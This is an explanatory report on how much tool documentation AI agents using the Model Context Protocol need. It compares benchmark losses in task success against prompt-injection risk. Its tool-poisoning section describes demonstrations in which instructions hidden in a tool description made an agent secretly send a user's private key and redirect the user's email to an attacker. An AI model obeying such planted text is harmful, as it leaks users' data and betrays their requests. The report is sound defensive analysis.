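# Withholding tool documentation from AI agents: effects on task performance and on prompt-injection risk

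## What does a model see of a tool, and who writes it?

On its own, a large language model can only produce text. To look up a price, send an email or change a file, it needs other software that turns some of that text into actions. The model and this software together are called an AI agent, and the actions available to it are its tools, such as "search the calendar" or "run this database query". The model normally does not see a tool's code. It relies on a short text by the tool's developer, containing a name, a *tool description* (free prose on what the tool does and when to use it) and an *input schema* (a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters with their types and often a prose note on each). The description and the parameter notes together are the *tool documentation*.

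The *operator*, who configures an agent and chooses its tools, often uses tool descriptions written by strangers. Some of them may be hostile, and a sentence in a description can steer an agent much as a sentence from its user does. One precaution is to shorten the descriptions, delete them, or leave only names and types. But the descriptions also help the agent choose the right tool and fill in its parameters, so cutting them makes more tasks fail.

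### From request to result

AI agents usually reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the protocol (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In their release post for the current version, the maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol has three roles. A *host* is the application that contains the model, such as a chat program or a code editor; a *server* is a program that offers tools; and a *client* is the part of the host that communicates with a server. A tool call then runs as follows.

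1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tools: names, descriptions, schemas.
2. The host copies these into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes anything, next to the user's request.
3. The model writes a call, which is only a tool name with values for the parameters.
4. The client passes the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the code.
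5. The server returns a *tool result*, text or data, which the host adds to the context. The model reads it and either answers the user or makes another call.

The copying in step 2 costs money. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in an early thread on the company's developer forum, *How to calculate the tokens when using function call*, function definitions go into the system message, count against the model's context limit and are billed as input. An operator may therefore want shorter descriptions for reasons unrelated to security. Another remedy is to defer loading rarely used tools until the model needs them, which OpenAI now allows. Developers also put their standing instructions in the system message, so when function definitions are placed there, a third party's tool description sits beside the operator's own rules.

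### What the specification allows, and whom it trusts

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools page of the specification's 28 July 2026 revision, lists seven fields for a tool. `title` and `icons` are for display to people, while the model works from `name`, `description` and `inputSchema`. An optional `outputSchema` defines the form of the results and can include prose notes. Optional `annotations` contain claims about the tool's behaviour, for instance that it is read-only.

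These fields differ considerably in how much text they can hold. A name should have at most 128 characters, drawn from letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. The description is free text that the protocol does not validate, as Shen and colleagues point out, and so are the notes nested inside the input schema. An operator who deletes every tool description but leaves the schemas unchanged is therefore still giving the model free text written by the server's developer.

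The specification's firmest rule on trust is that clients must treat annotations, the field that matters least to the model, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's overview, in a draft of June 2026, words the principle more broadly to cover "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", and states that the protocol cannot enforce it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change on this point in the July revision. In a March post on annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The question is harder for descriptions, because a client can ignore an annotation and lose little, but a description is useful only if the model reads it.

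The Model Context Protocol specification lets implementations expose tools through any interface they choose, so an operator can have the host trim a tool's description between steps 1 and 2. An April 2026 draft called the description "optional", and the July text drops the word. That probably makes no difference to the operator, because the rule concerns what a server sends.

### One tool at five levels of documentation

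Suppose that a weather service offers the following tool, invented for illustration.

```json
{
  "name": "get_rainfall",
  "description": "Returns daily rainfall totals recorded at the weather station nearest to a place. Use it for past dates only; for predictions use get_forecast. A single call covers at most 31 days, so split longer periods. Days without a reading are missing from the result and do not mean zero rain.",
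  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "place": {"type": "string", "description": "Town and two-letter country code, e.g. Leeds, GB"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "description": "Last day, inclusive, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "description": "mm or in; mm if omitted"}
    },
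    "required": ["place", "start", "end"]
  }
}
```

An operator could show the model all of this or progressively less. The counts below are rough token estimates for compact JSON. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process and providers bill for.

| Level | Tool description | Parameter notes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | All four sentences | Kept | 175 |
| Truncated text (120 characters) | First sentence, then "Use it for past dates only; for predic" | Kept | 140 |
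| One line of purpose | "Returns past daily rainfall for a place." | Kept | 125 |
| Schema with parameter notes | None | Kept | 110 |
| Bare schema | None | None | 55 |

Truncation at 120 characters removes the pointer to `get_forecast`, the 31-day limit and the rule about missing days. Losing the limit matters less than losing the rule. An agent that asks for a whole quarter will probably get an error, and the specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry, which takes one extra call. Without the rule about missing days, the agent adds up the days it received and reports a total that is too low, and no error alerts it to the mistake.

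The single line of purpose saves only a few more tokens. It keeps the word "past", the most useful part of the second sentence, but omits the station, so the model has no hint that the figure may come from some miles away. With no description at all, the model has to infer the tool's purpose from its name. `get_rainfall` conveys most of that purpose, but it doesn't specify past rainfall, so the model could call it for a question about next week's rain.

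The bare schema halves the count again by removing the details of how to fill in the call: the country code, the date format, whether the last day counts, and what to write for inches. A strict server will reject a badly formed date, but a lenient one may read 03/04/2026 as the wrong day and return a plausible answer. JSON Schema, the notation for these lists, can express some of these details without prose, such as the allowed values for `unit`, but a bare schema in the strict sense keeps only names and types.

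*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a silent failure in a server for Yahoo Finance data. Its description offered a choice between a period and "start and end", but didn't name the date parameters or give their format. The model used broad periods instead, and fetched several years of prices for questions about a few weeks. It still answered the questions, but more slowly and at greater expense. A revised description with explicit parameter names and a date format fixed the problem.

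The levels in the table also involve different operations, and experiments on "shorter descriptions" may have tested any of them. *Truncating* cuts the text at a fixed length and keeps whatever the developer wrote first. *Compressing* rewrites the text in fewer words, so the result depends on the judgement of the rewriter (a person or another model). *Stripping* deletes a field, or a labelled part of one, regardless of its content. Hasan and colleagues, for instance, divide each description into components such as purpose, guidelines, limitations and examples, and leave out whole components. Agents that do well with compressed descriptions may not do well with truncated ones of the same length.

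### Who writes the text

Most of what a model sees of a tool is written by people the operator has never met. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of publicly available MCP servers at over 16,000 by August 2025. Companies such as Google and Oracle publish official servers, but community developers wrote the great majority. Anyone can release a server through GitHub or the package registry npm, and the sites that list servers had no robust auditing. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

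Most of this text is carelessly written rather than malicious. Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 servers, 23 of them official and 80 from the community, and had three language models grade each description against a rubric. In this grading, 56% of the descriptions failed to state the tool's purpose clearly, and about 90% did not adequately explain its limitations. Official servers did not score significantly better than community ones. The exact percentages deserve some caution because models did the grading, but they suggest that the "full text" an operator might cut is often already incomplete.

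Even a careful description both describes the tool and instructs the model. Hasan and colleagues call it a "requirement-like specification" and a "prompt-like instruction". In the rainfall tool, "Use it for past dates only" states a fact about the software and directs the model's behaviour. The specification encourages this by advising developers whose tools create something temporary, such as a shopping basket, to state in the description when it expires, so that the model can take this into account. Some good descriptions contain far more instructions. The one that Hasan and colleagues present as an example of high quality, for a tool called Sequential Thinking, ends with ten directives under the words "You should", including to ignore irrelevant information and to provide a single correct final answer, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove an essential part of the description.

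A hostile tool description has the same form as a legitimate one. The model receives one continuous text, and the protocol does not enforce a boundary between reference material and instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these attacks, wrote in April 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

### Tool poisoning

*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry, instead of in the user's request. *Tool poisoning* is indirect prompt injection through a tool's metadata, most often its description. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, together with two demonstrations against Cursor, a popular coding agent.

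For the first, the researchers built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description also told the model to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, pass their contents in a spare text parameter, and not mention doing so. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified view that hid the stolen key, so the call looked like ordinary addition.

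The second demonstration is more troubling for an operator because the agent did not need to call the malicious tool. The agent had a trustworthy email tool from one server and the bogus addition tool from another. The addition tool's description now claimed that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to send a message, it used the legitimate email tool but sent the message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The malicious description only had to be in the agent's context, so an agent that declines to use suspicious tools gives an operator little protection. Invariant Labs added that a server can change a description after the user has approved it, so a review at installation offers no lasting assurance.

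A company that sells defences prepared these attacks on a single product. The attacks show that tool poisoning is possible, and later benchmarks measured how often it succeeds. They also illustrate the case for withholding text, because in both attacks the instructions were in prose that a bare schema would have left out.

### The two quantities to compare

Let T be the *task success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly by the benchmark's own check, and A the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For a reduced level of documentation d, the comparison is between

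- task success lost: T(full) − T(d)
- attack success removed: A(full) − A(d)

with the same model and tools throughout, the same tasks behind both values of T and the same attacks behind both values of A. Both differences come out in percentage points, which makes it tempting to subtract one from the other. That would be a mistake. A failed rainfall query may cost a retry, while a leaked login key may cost far more, and A counts only the cases in which somebody attacks. For an operator who wrote all the tool descriptions in-house, a large fall in A under tool poisoning may be worth almost nothing.

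## What happens to task performance when only the schema is left?

In the most direct test, *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) ran two OpenAI models on the same tasks with full tool documentation and again with every tool description and parameter note deleted, which left only the schema. On the harder tasks, GPT-4's success rate fell from 50% to 34%. Later experiments mostly found smaller losses, but many of them removed less text or used tasks that depend on it less.

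### The 2023 experiment

ToolTalk consists of 78 conversations between a user and a digital assistant with 28 simulated tools for things like email, calendars, alarms and weather. The model sees all 28 tools at once. The 50 hard conversations each require at least three calls, and the 28 easy ones each end in a single call, one for each tool. An agent succeeds only if it makes every call in the reference solution and takes no incorrect action.

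Each cell in the table gives the percentage with full documentation, followed by the percentage with the bare schema. Recall is the share of required calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that were required.

| Model and subset | Success | Recall | Precision | Incorrect action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hard | 50.0 → 34.0 | 79.0 → 64.3 | 74.9 → 40.6 | 25.1 → 13.0 |
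| GPT-3.5, hard | 26.0 → 16.0 | 69.7 → 62.6 | 54.6 → 40.1 | 23.9 → 11.8 |
| GPT-4, easy | 92.8 → 85.7 | 96.4 → 92.9 | 69.2 → 52.0 | 3.8 → 5.7 |
| GPT-3.5, easy | 85.7 → 82.1 | 89.3 → 85.7 | 42.4 → 35.8 | 5.0 → 2.2 |

With only the schema, GPT-4 succeeded on two fewer of the easy conversations and GPT-3.5 on one fewer. When a task needs a single call and the tool has a name like `SendEmail` or `DeleteAlarm`, the name is usually enough.

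On the full set, GPT-4's failed turns rose from 50 to 68. Farn and Shin automatically sorted these failures into three kinds, given here as counts converted from percentages. Planning failures, in which the agent left out a necessary tool or used the wrong one, rose from 21 to 41. Calls to the right tool with wrong arguments rose from 13 to 16, and premature calls, made before the user had supplied the necessary details, fell from 16 to 11.

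In the transcripts, both models tended to call a tool with a wrongly formatted argument, receive an error, and try again in the same wrong format. Eventually they stopped and replied to the user without making the remaining calls in that turn. Much of the loss in performance therefore probably came from not knowing small facts, such as how to write a time of day, and less from trouble planning or guessing what the tools were for.

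The incorrect action rate roughly halved on the hard conversations, but this is doubtful evidence that an undocumented agent is safer, because failed calls lower the rate. An action counts as incorrect only if it changes something, matches nothing in the reference solution and runs without an error, while calls that fail still count in the denominator. Suppose an agent makes four calls that run without an error, one of them incorrect, for a rate of 25%. If it makes the same four calls plus four malformed ones that fail, the rate drops to 12.5%, although the agent has done the same harm. Farn and Shin suggest that the tools had become harder to use, so fewer calls of any kind succeeded.

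The recall and precision columns support this. Recall divided by precision gives the approximate number of calls made per required call, which rises from about 1.05 to 1.6 for GPT-4 on the hard set. If the share of calls that change something stayed constant, the number of incorrect actions fell by about a fifth, not by half.

The benchmark may have reduced the performance loss by replacing the agent's own calls with the reference calls after each turn. An agent without documentation could therefore copy correctly formatted calls from earlier turns, whereas in a real deployment it would see only its own failed attempts.

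### How certain is the drop?

GPT-4's result amounts to 25 successes against 17 in 50 conversations. If these came from two independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 0.097

and the 95% interval would run from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 35. On that reading the data are compatible with no effect at all.

But both conditions used the same 50 conversations, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. Its result depends on how many conversations changed outcome in each direction. The published tables do not include these counts, so we know only the net change, which is eight. If eight conversations went from success to failure and none went the other way, a sign test gives a probability of about 0.008 that chance alone would produce a split this lopsided. The probability is about 0.04 with ten against two, and about 0.08 with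 twelve against four.

The result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Success fell in all four rows of the table, which adds some confidence, but less than four separate experiments would, because both models were tested on the same conversations.

### Removing one kind of text at a time

An operator might want to know which of the things missing from a bare schema matters most. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) altered them separately in *TOOLSANDBOX*, a benchmark built at Apple with 34 tools and a simulated user. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 by how closely its actions match a list of milestones. A half-finished task earns partial credit, so the scores are not success rates.

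The researchers use "scrambling" for all four alterations, although three are deletions. They either replaced informative tool names with vague ones (`messages_0` for `send_message`) or deleted the tool's one-line summary, the parameter notes, or the types. In every case they also added three irrelevant tools, so the right baseline is the score with full text and the same three irrelevant tools. The table shows the change from that baseline for the seven strongest models. Six weaker models scored below 40 even with full text.

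| Model | Full text | Vague tool name | No summary | No parameter notes | No types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | −2.6 | −5.7 | −2.0 | −3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68.6 | +2.2 | +2.9 | −2.8 | +2.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 64.5 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.5 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.1 | −0.9 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −8.7 |
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | +7.2 | +1.9 | −4.4 | +1.0 |
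| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.9 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Average | 64.8 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Each score comes from only 129 scenarios, so individual scores deserve little trust. GPT-4, for example, gained seven points when its tools lost their meaningful names, which is hard to explain except as noise. Lu and colleagues highlight GPT-4o's sensitivity to missing summaries and Gemini's to missing types. These effects may be real, but some scores rose by similar amounts when information was removed. The averages suggest that parameter notes matter somewhat more than summaries, and that no single deletion matters much.

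These losses are probably small because each piece of text can stand in for another. Without its summary, `send_message` still has its name, a parameter note that reads "Phone number to send a message to", and a warning that the call fails if cellular service is off. If the model supplies the wrong type, the error message gives the expected one. The researchers included this feature to keep every task solvable. Deleting everything at once removes the substitutes too, so a bare schema could reduce performance by well over the sum of these losses.

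In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed all the documentation at once. They took 212 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built on public web services, and used a language model to fill gaps in the services' documentation. They then tested nine models with full documentation, without tool descriptions, without parameter notes, and with what they call "null" documentation. They do not define "null" exactly, but their discussion implies that tool and parameter names remained.

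All nine models did worse with null documentation, with losses ranging from 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o (64.9% to 62.4%) to 6.3 for InternLM2.5 7B, a small open model. A loss of 2.5 points is about five tasks, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single figure. For eight of the nine, removing the parameter notes hurt performance more than removing the tool descriptions, which fits the formatting errors in ToolTalk.

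GPT-4 lost 16 points in ToolTalk, while GPT-4o lost only 2.5 in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues. Better models may explain part of the gap, but GPT-3.5 took part in both experiments, and it lost 10 points from a base of 26 in ToolTalk and 6 from a base of 64 in the other. Differences in the tasks and the scoring must explain much of the gap. In ToolTalk, many of the tools change a calendar or an inbox, and a single incorrect action makes the whole conversation count as a failure. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had completed the task, so a roundabout solution could pass more easily.

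### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have run a comparable test on recent models. The cleanest test is in *Draw2Think* (2026), which connects Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, to the geometry program GeoGebra. The model constructs a figure through tool calls and reads measurements from it. On 396 problems, cutting the tool documentation to bare signatures lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4%, a difference of about seven problems. The share of tool calls that failed rose from 5.7% to 8.3%.

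This loss is small, but Gemini can solve most of these problems without tools. In a test on a slightly different set of problems, removing every tool for querying the figure lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points. Deleting the descriptions therefore lowered accuracy about a third as much as removing the query tools.

The number of problems in which the model used tools but gave a final answer without an explicit measurement behind it also rose, from 7 to 32. This change mostly doesn't show up in accuracy, because in geometry the model can often reason its way to the right answer anyway. Without checking, though, it could only guess whether a customer's parcel had left the warehouse.

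*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini under conditions that were harsher in one respect, because the tools had names like `function_1`. One set of tasks required simple calls, such as fetching the weather, with a choice of two to four tools. Both models scored zero when they had the real description but no information about parameters, because they repeatedly called the tools with no arguments. GPT-5 scored 0.75 when it had parameter names but no description, after a rewording step that added no trials of the tools, and 0.95 when it had complete documentation. For simple calls, parameter names helped far more than the description.

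Their chess experiment gave the opposite result. The agent could consult four chess engines with identical schemas, each strong in one phase of the game and random in the others. GPT-5 chose the best engine 64.4% of the time with accurate descriptions and 23.5% without them, which is about chance. With three engines that differed only in strength, the figures were 100% and 24.9%. Names such as `endgame_engine` would presumably have prevented most of this drop. But when neither names nor types distinguish the tools, the model can only use the descriptions to choose between them.

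*AlphaDiana* (2026) reports newer results that are harder to interpret. It removed tool descriptions and related instructions from two agent programs, ZeroClaw and OpenCode, running the models Qwen and Kimi on science and mathematics questions. Accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with ZeroClaw and rose in three of four with OpenCode. The change also affected which tools were available, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of missing text from that of missing tools. The results do suggest that a simpler set of actions can help an agent that barely needs tools.

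No one seems to have repeated the ToolTalk experiment on a leading 2026 model, with dozens of tools that change things in the world. The recent results make it plausible that the loss would now be smaller than 16 points, but they come from geometry and short function calls, where an agent can do little damage.

### What can a schema express without prose?

Formatting errors caused much of the trouble in 2023, and a schema can prevent many of those without a sentence of prose. JSON Schema has keywords for allowed values, patterns, numeric limits, defaults and standard formats. Here is the rainfall tool from the previous section, rewritten to use them:

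```json
{
  "name": "get_past_daily_rainfall",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "town": {"type": "string"},
      "country_code": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}$"},
      "first_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "last_date_inclusive": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["mm", "in"], "default": "mm"}
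    },
    "required": ["town", "country_code", "first_date", "last_date_inclusive"]
  }
}
```

This is more than a bare schema, but it contains no free text. The name now excludes forecasts, the dates have a format, and the model can see that the range includes the last day. An operator who renames parameters like this needs a host that translates the new names back before calling the server. Farn and Shin kept only names and types, so their result does not show how much of the loss such constraints would recover.

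The schema still lacks several facts from the original description. It cannot limit the period to 31 days, because JSON Schema cannot compare one parameter with another. It also omits the pointer to `get_forecast`, the note about the nearest station and the rule about missing days. That rule concerns the result, not the input, and even an output schema could express it only in a prose note.

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) sorts the useful contents of documentation into five kinds:

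- when to use this tool and when to use another
- which values must come from an earlier call to a different tool
- what the output contains
- constraints on a single parameter
- constraints that link two parameters

A schema handles the fourth well. It handles the fifth partly, since it can require one parameter whenever another is present. The others mostly need prose or very long names. In one of the paper's examples, a video service has a parameter whose value must come from a status check, and only after that check reports that the film is finished. Types cannot express this because the value is just a string.

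A schema also omits a tool's side effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a description list rate limits, required permissions and effects on the outside world. Its example is a tool that sends real email, described with the instruction "use only after user confirmation". A schema for that tool would contain a recipient, a subject and a body, and would look the same if the tool only saved a draft. The protocol's annotations can mark a tool as destructive, but they help only when the operator trusts the server.

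Real descriptions already lack much of this information. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, 3.3% of the original descriptions examined stated when to use the tool and 9.9% gave constraints on parameters. Deleting descriptions like these should reduce performance only slightly. ToolTalk's documentation was verbose and complete, so its 16-point drop is probably closer to the effect of deleting good documentation than typical documentation.

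### Familiar tools and worked examples

An operator who distrusts descriptions might replace them with a few worked examples, each pairing a request with the calls that fulfil it. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared descriptions with examples on 200 command-line tools. They renamed real Google Cloud commands so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. For example, `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. Each of the 50 questions needed at least two commands. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

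| Text given to the model | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor examples | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Best set of examples, no documentation | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation, no examples | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Examples added nothing once gpt-3.5-turbo had the documentation, and it scored between 0.42 and 0.44 with both. A handful of examples cannot show every command and option among 200 tools. In one case, the model needed an option called `--port`, which was not in the examples, and used `-P` instead, as in a well-known Linux command.

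These differences overstate what an operator would lose by moving to a bare schema, because without documentation the models in this experiment had no list of commands or parameters. The same limitation applies to an image-reasoning benchmark in the paper, on which gpt-3.5-turbo scored 63.4% with documentation and zero with neither documentation nor examples. The documentation there included the function signatures, so removing it removed them too.

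The effect of removing documentation depended heavily on how familiar the tools were. On science questions that used common tools such as a search engine, the model scored 79.9% with documentation and 78.3% without. The gap was wider on mathematics problems involving tables, where it scored 92.7% with documentation and 84.1% without. gpt-3.5-turbo also did better than the older model on the renamed commands, partly because it could handle ordinary Linux commands such as `touch`, which Hsieh and colleagues had not renamed. Providing only the schema may therefore do little harm for a popular public service, because the model was trained on its documentation, but a company's internal tools lack this advantage. The `-P` mistake also shows that a model can misuse a private tool because it resembles a public one.

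Newer models still have difficulty learning from examples alone. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) tested five models on three datasets with demonstrations in place of documentation, and found that even the best models struggled.

### What an agent can learn from its mistakes

An error message can give the agent information that was removed from the documentation. In ToolSandbox, an agent that tries to send a text message while cellular service is off gets a connection error, and a capable model then turns the service on and tries again. Similarly, an error that states the expected date format replaces the missing parameter note, though the agent has to make one extra call. When the error reports only that the call failed, the model has to guess, which models in 2023 did badly.

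Many mistakes produce no error. Xiong and colleagues inserted a false step into otherwise correct runs and measured how often the agent still completed the task. The completion rate of Qwen2.5 72B, an open model, fell by only 0.2 points when the false step was a call with empty parameters. It fell by 13 points when the call had a wrong but valid value, because the tool returned a plausible result and the agent carried on with it. GPT-4o lost about two points in both cases. Bare schemas make this kind of mistake more likely because, without a description of what a parameter means, a model can easily choose a wrong value that the server accepts.

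Agents can also explore tools on purpose. In Hallinan and colleagues' system, ToolObserver, the agent attempts a task, then a second model reads the record of calls and results and writes or corrects the documentation before the next attempt. On the simple function calls with no parameter information, this raised GPT-5's score from zero to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with the true documentation. With no text except anonymous tool names, the score reached 0.80 after an average of three to four rounds.

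The method worked much less well on chess. GPT-5's rate of choosing the best engine rose only from 23.5% to 40.1% in the set with four specialists, and from 24.9% to 29.1% in the set with three strengths. Agents quickly learn by trial and error which inputs a tool accepts, but they learn far more slowly when to prefer one tool to another, because a poor choice of engine still returns a legal move.

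Recovery also depends on how many tools the agent has to choose from. It can try them all if there are two to four, but with 28, as in ToolTalk, it has to infer most of their purposes from their names. None of these experiments varied both the number of tools and the amount of documentation, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Experimenting on live systems

Agents with less documentation make more calls. Hallinan and colleagues gave GPT-5 hard research questions and nine specialised search tools. Without tool descriptions, it made 10.0 calls per question instead of 7.0 and answered fewer questions correctly (18.1% against 22.5%). In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), researchers withheld descriptions of the data instead of the tools, and three agents each made between three and nine more calls per attempt as they investigated the databases themselves. Accuracy sometimes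 fell and sometimes rose, and total costs hardly changed.

Extra searches and database queries are mostly harmless, but extra calls to a tool that sends messages, deletes data or makes payments can do damage, and an agent with a bare schema may have no way to know which kind of tool it is calling. Farn and Shin give the example of a mistaken call to `DeleteAlarm`, after which the user oversleeps. The same concern applies to methods that explore tools systematically. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which a model "plays" with each tool to discover how it behaves. This is a sensible way to document a currency converter, but using it on a payment system requires a test copy of that system.

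The experiments above used simulated tools or tools that mostly retrieve information, so they do not show how often an agent without tool documentation damages a live system. The nearest evidence is the incorrect action rate in ToolTalk, which fell partly because so many calls failed. If a more capable model guessed the call format correctly, its mistaken calls would run instead of failing.

An agent with a browser or a command line may also look for the missing documentation elsewhere, such as in the tool's manual, its source code or a forum answer. This is plausible, especially for coding agents, which often read documentation as part of their work. ToolTalk and ToolSandbox offered no such access, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often agents do this. Searching would expose the agent to indirect prompt injection from whatever page it found, and the operator cannot review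 that page before deployment, as they could a tool description. Error messages raise a similar problem, because the agent is supposed to recover using errors written by the same server that wrote the deleted description.

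## How far can descriptions be shortened before performance suffers?

An operator can shorten a tool description instead of deleting it. Experiments suggest that this usually has little effect on performance when the cuts are based on content. Agents did about as well without filler, repetition and most worked examples. Cutting descriptions to a fixed length clearly hurt performance, as did deleting a single sentence that stated an unusual rule. How much can be cut also depends on the original description, and most published descriptions contain little unnecessary text.

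### Most descriptions are already thin

Hasan and colleagues had their three grading models score each of the 856 descriptions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and counted an average below 3 on any criterion as a defect. By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. Besides the unclear purposes and missing limitations, 89.3% gave too little guidance on when to use the tool, 84.3% explained the parameters poorly, and 77.9% had weak or missing examples.

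The standard is demanding, since one low score out of six is enough to miss it and the rubric calls for at least three or four sentences. But many of the descriptions are minimal. In PayPal's official server, the description of the `create_invoice` tool reads "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Deleting that sentence would hurt an agent very little, because the tool's name conveys nearly the same thing. Descriptions like this leave little to shorten, so Hasan and colleagues began by making the descriptions longer.

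### What longer descriptions did

They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the descriptions of 202 tools to cover five components:

- purpose: what the tool does
- guidelines: when and how to use it
- limitations: where it fails or behaves oddly
- parameter explanation: what each input means
- examples: sample calls with their results

The researchers also ran each tool with at least one request meant to succeed and one meant to fail, so the examples and some of the limitations came from real behaviour. Agents then attempted the 231 tasks of MCP-Universe, a benchmark with six domains, including finance, navigation and web search. A task counts as a success only if the result passes every automated check.

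| Model | Success with original → enriched text (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2 → 29.4 | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9 → 26.0 | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7 → 25.3 | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6 → 21.2 | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The study's headline results, a gain of 5.85 percentage points in task success and a 67.46% increase in steps, are medians of the four rows above. Much of the gain came from finance, where every model improved by 15 to 32.5 points. Across the 23 combinations of model and domain that ran, the median gain was 2.6 points.

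For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues reused the original-text results from the paper that introduced the benchmark, because repeating those runs would have been expensive. Only Qwen3-Next ran the tasks with both versions in the same environment. With the enriched text, it solved 49 tasks instead of 36 (p = 0.02) and took fewer steps. The increase in steps appears only in comparisons between different set-ups. However, Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version of the enriched text, without parameter explanations or examples, to fit its context window, and this could instead be why its steps didn't increase. Operators therefore can't assume that longer descriptions will make an agent slower.

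Enrichment also made performance worse in four of the study's 24 combinations of model and domain (16.67%). In three of them, the difference was a single task. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved five fewer of the 55 web-search tasks, but the researchers had replaced the benchmark's search server. These results are weak evidence that good extra text does harm.

### Which components matter?

Hasan and colleagues then removed components from the enriched text in five combinations of model and domain, chosen to include some where enrichment had helped and some where it had hurt. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first row comes from the borrowed baselines, and the last column gives the total number of tasks solved, calculated from the percentages.

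| Text shown | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Location, GPT-4.1 | Repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 | Solved, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41 |
| All five components | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 57 |
| All but examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 | 52 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 | 52 |
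| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 50 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 | 49 |
| Purpose and parameter explanation | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 40 |

In finance, GPT-4.1 did better with purpose and guidelines alone than with the full text (67.5% against 57.5%). In location tasks, it did worse with the same cut (20% against 31%). These gaps are only four tasks out of 40 and five out of 45, so both could easily be chance. The researchers compared the full text, the best shorter version and the version without examples in each column, and found no significant differences (p > 0.20). The best shorter version also has an unfair advantage, because they picked it after seeing the results.

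The totals are a little more informative, although they mix models and domains. Agents solved 57 tasks with the full text and between 49 and 52 with four of the five reduced versions, a loss of three or four percentage points. With the version containing purpose and parameter explanation, they solved only 40. Parameter explanations may have helped less here than in the earlier experiments, where deleting parameter notes hurt more than deleting summaries, because the agent always had the input schema, which contained some of the same information.

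Operators should be careful about applying this table to the descriptions servers actually publish. All the reduced versions are excerpts from the enriched text, and the purpose and guidelines together may well be longer than the original description. The results therefore show that an agent can do without parts of a thorough description, but not that a typical one can lose half its words. Every version also kept the purpose along with the schema, so the study can't be compared directly with ToolTalk, where deleting all the prose lowered GPT-4's score by 16 points.

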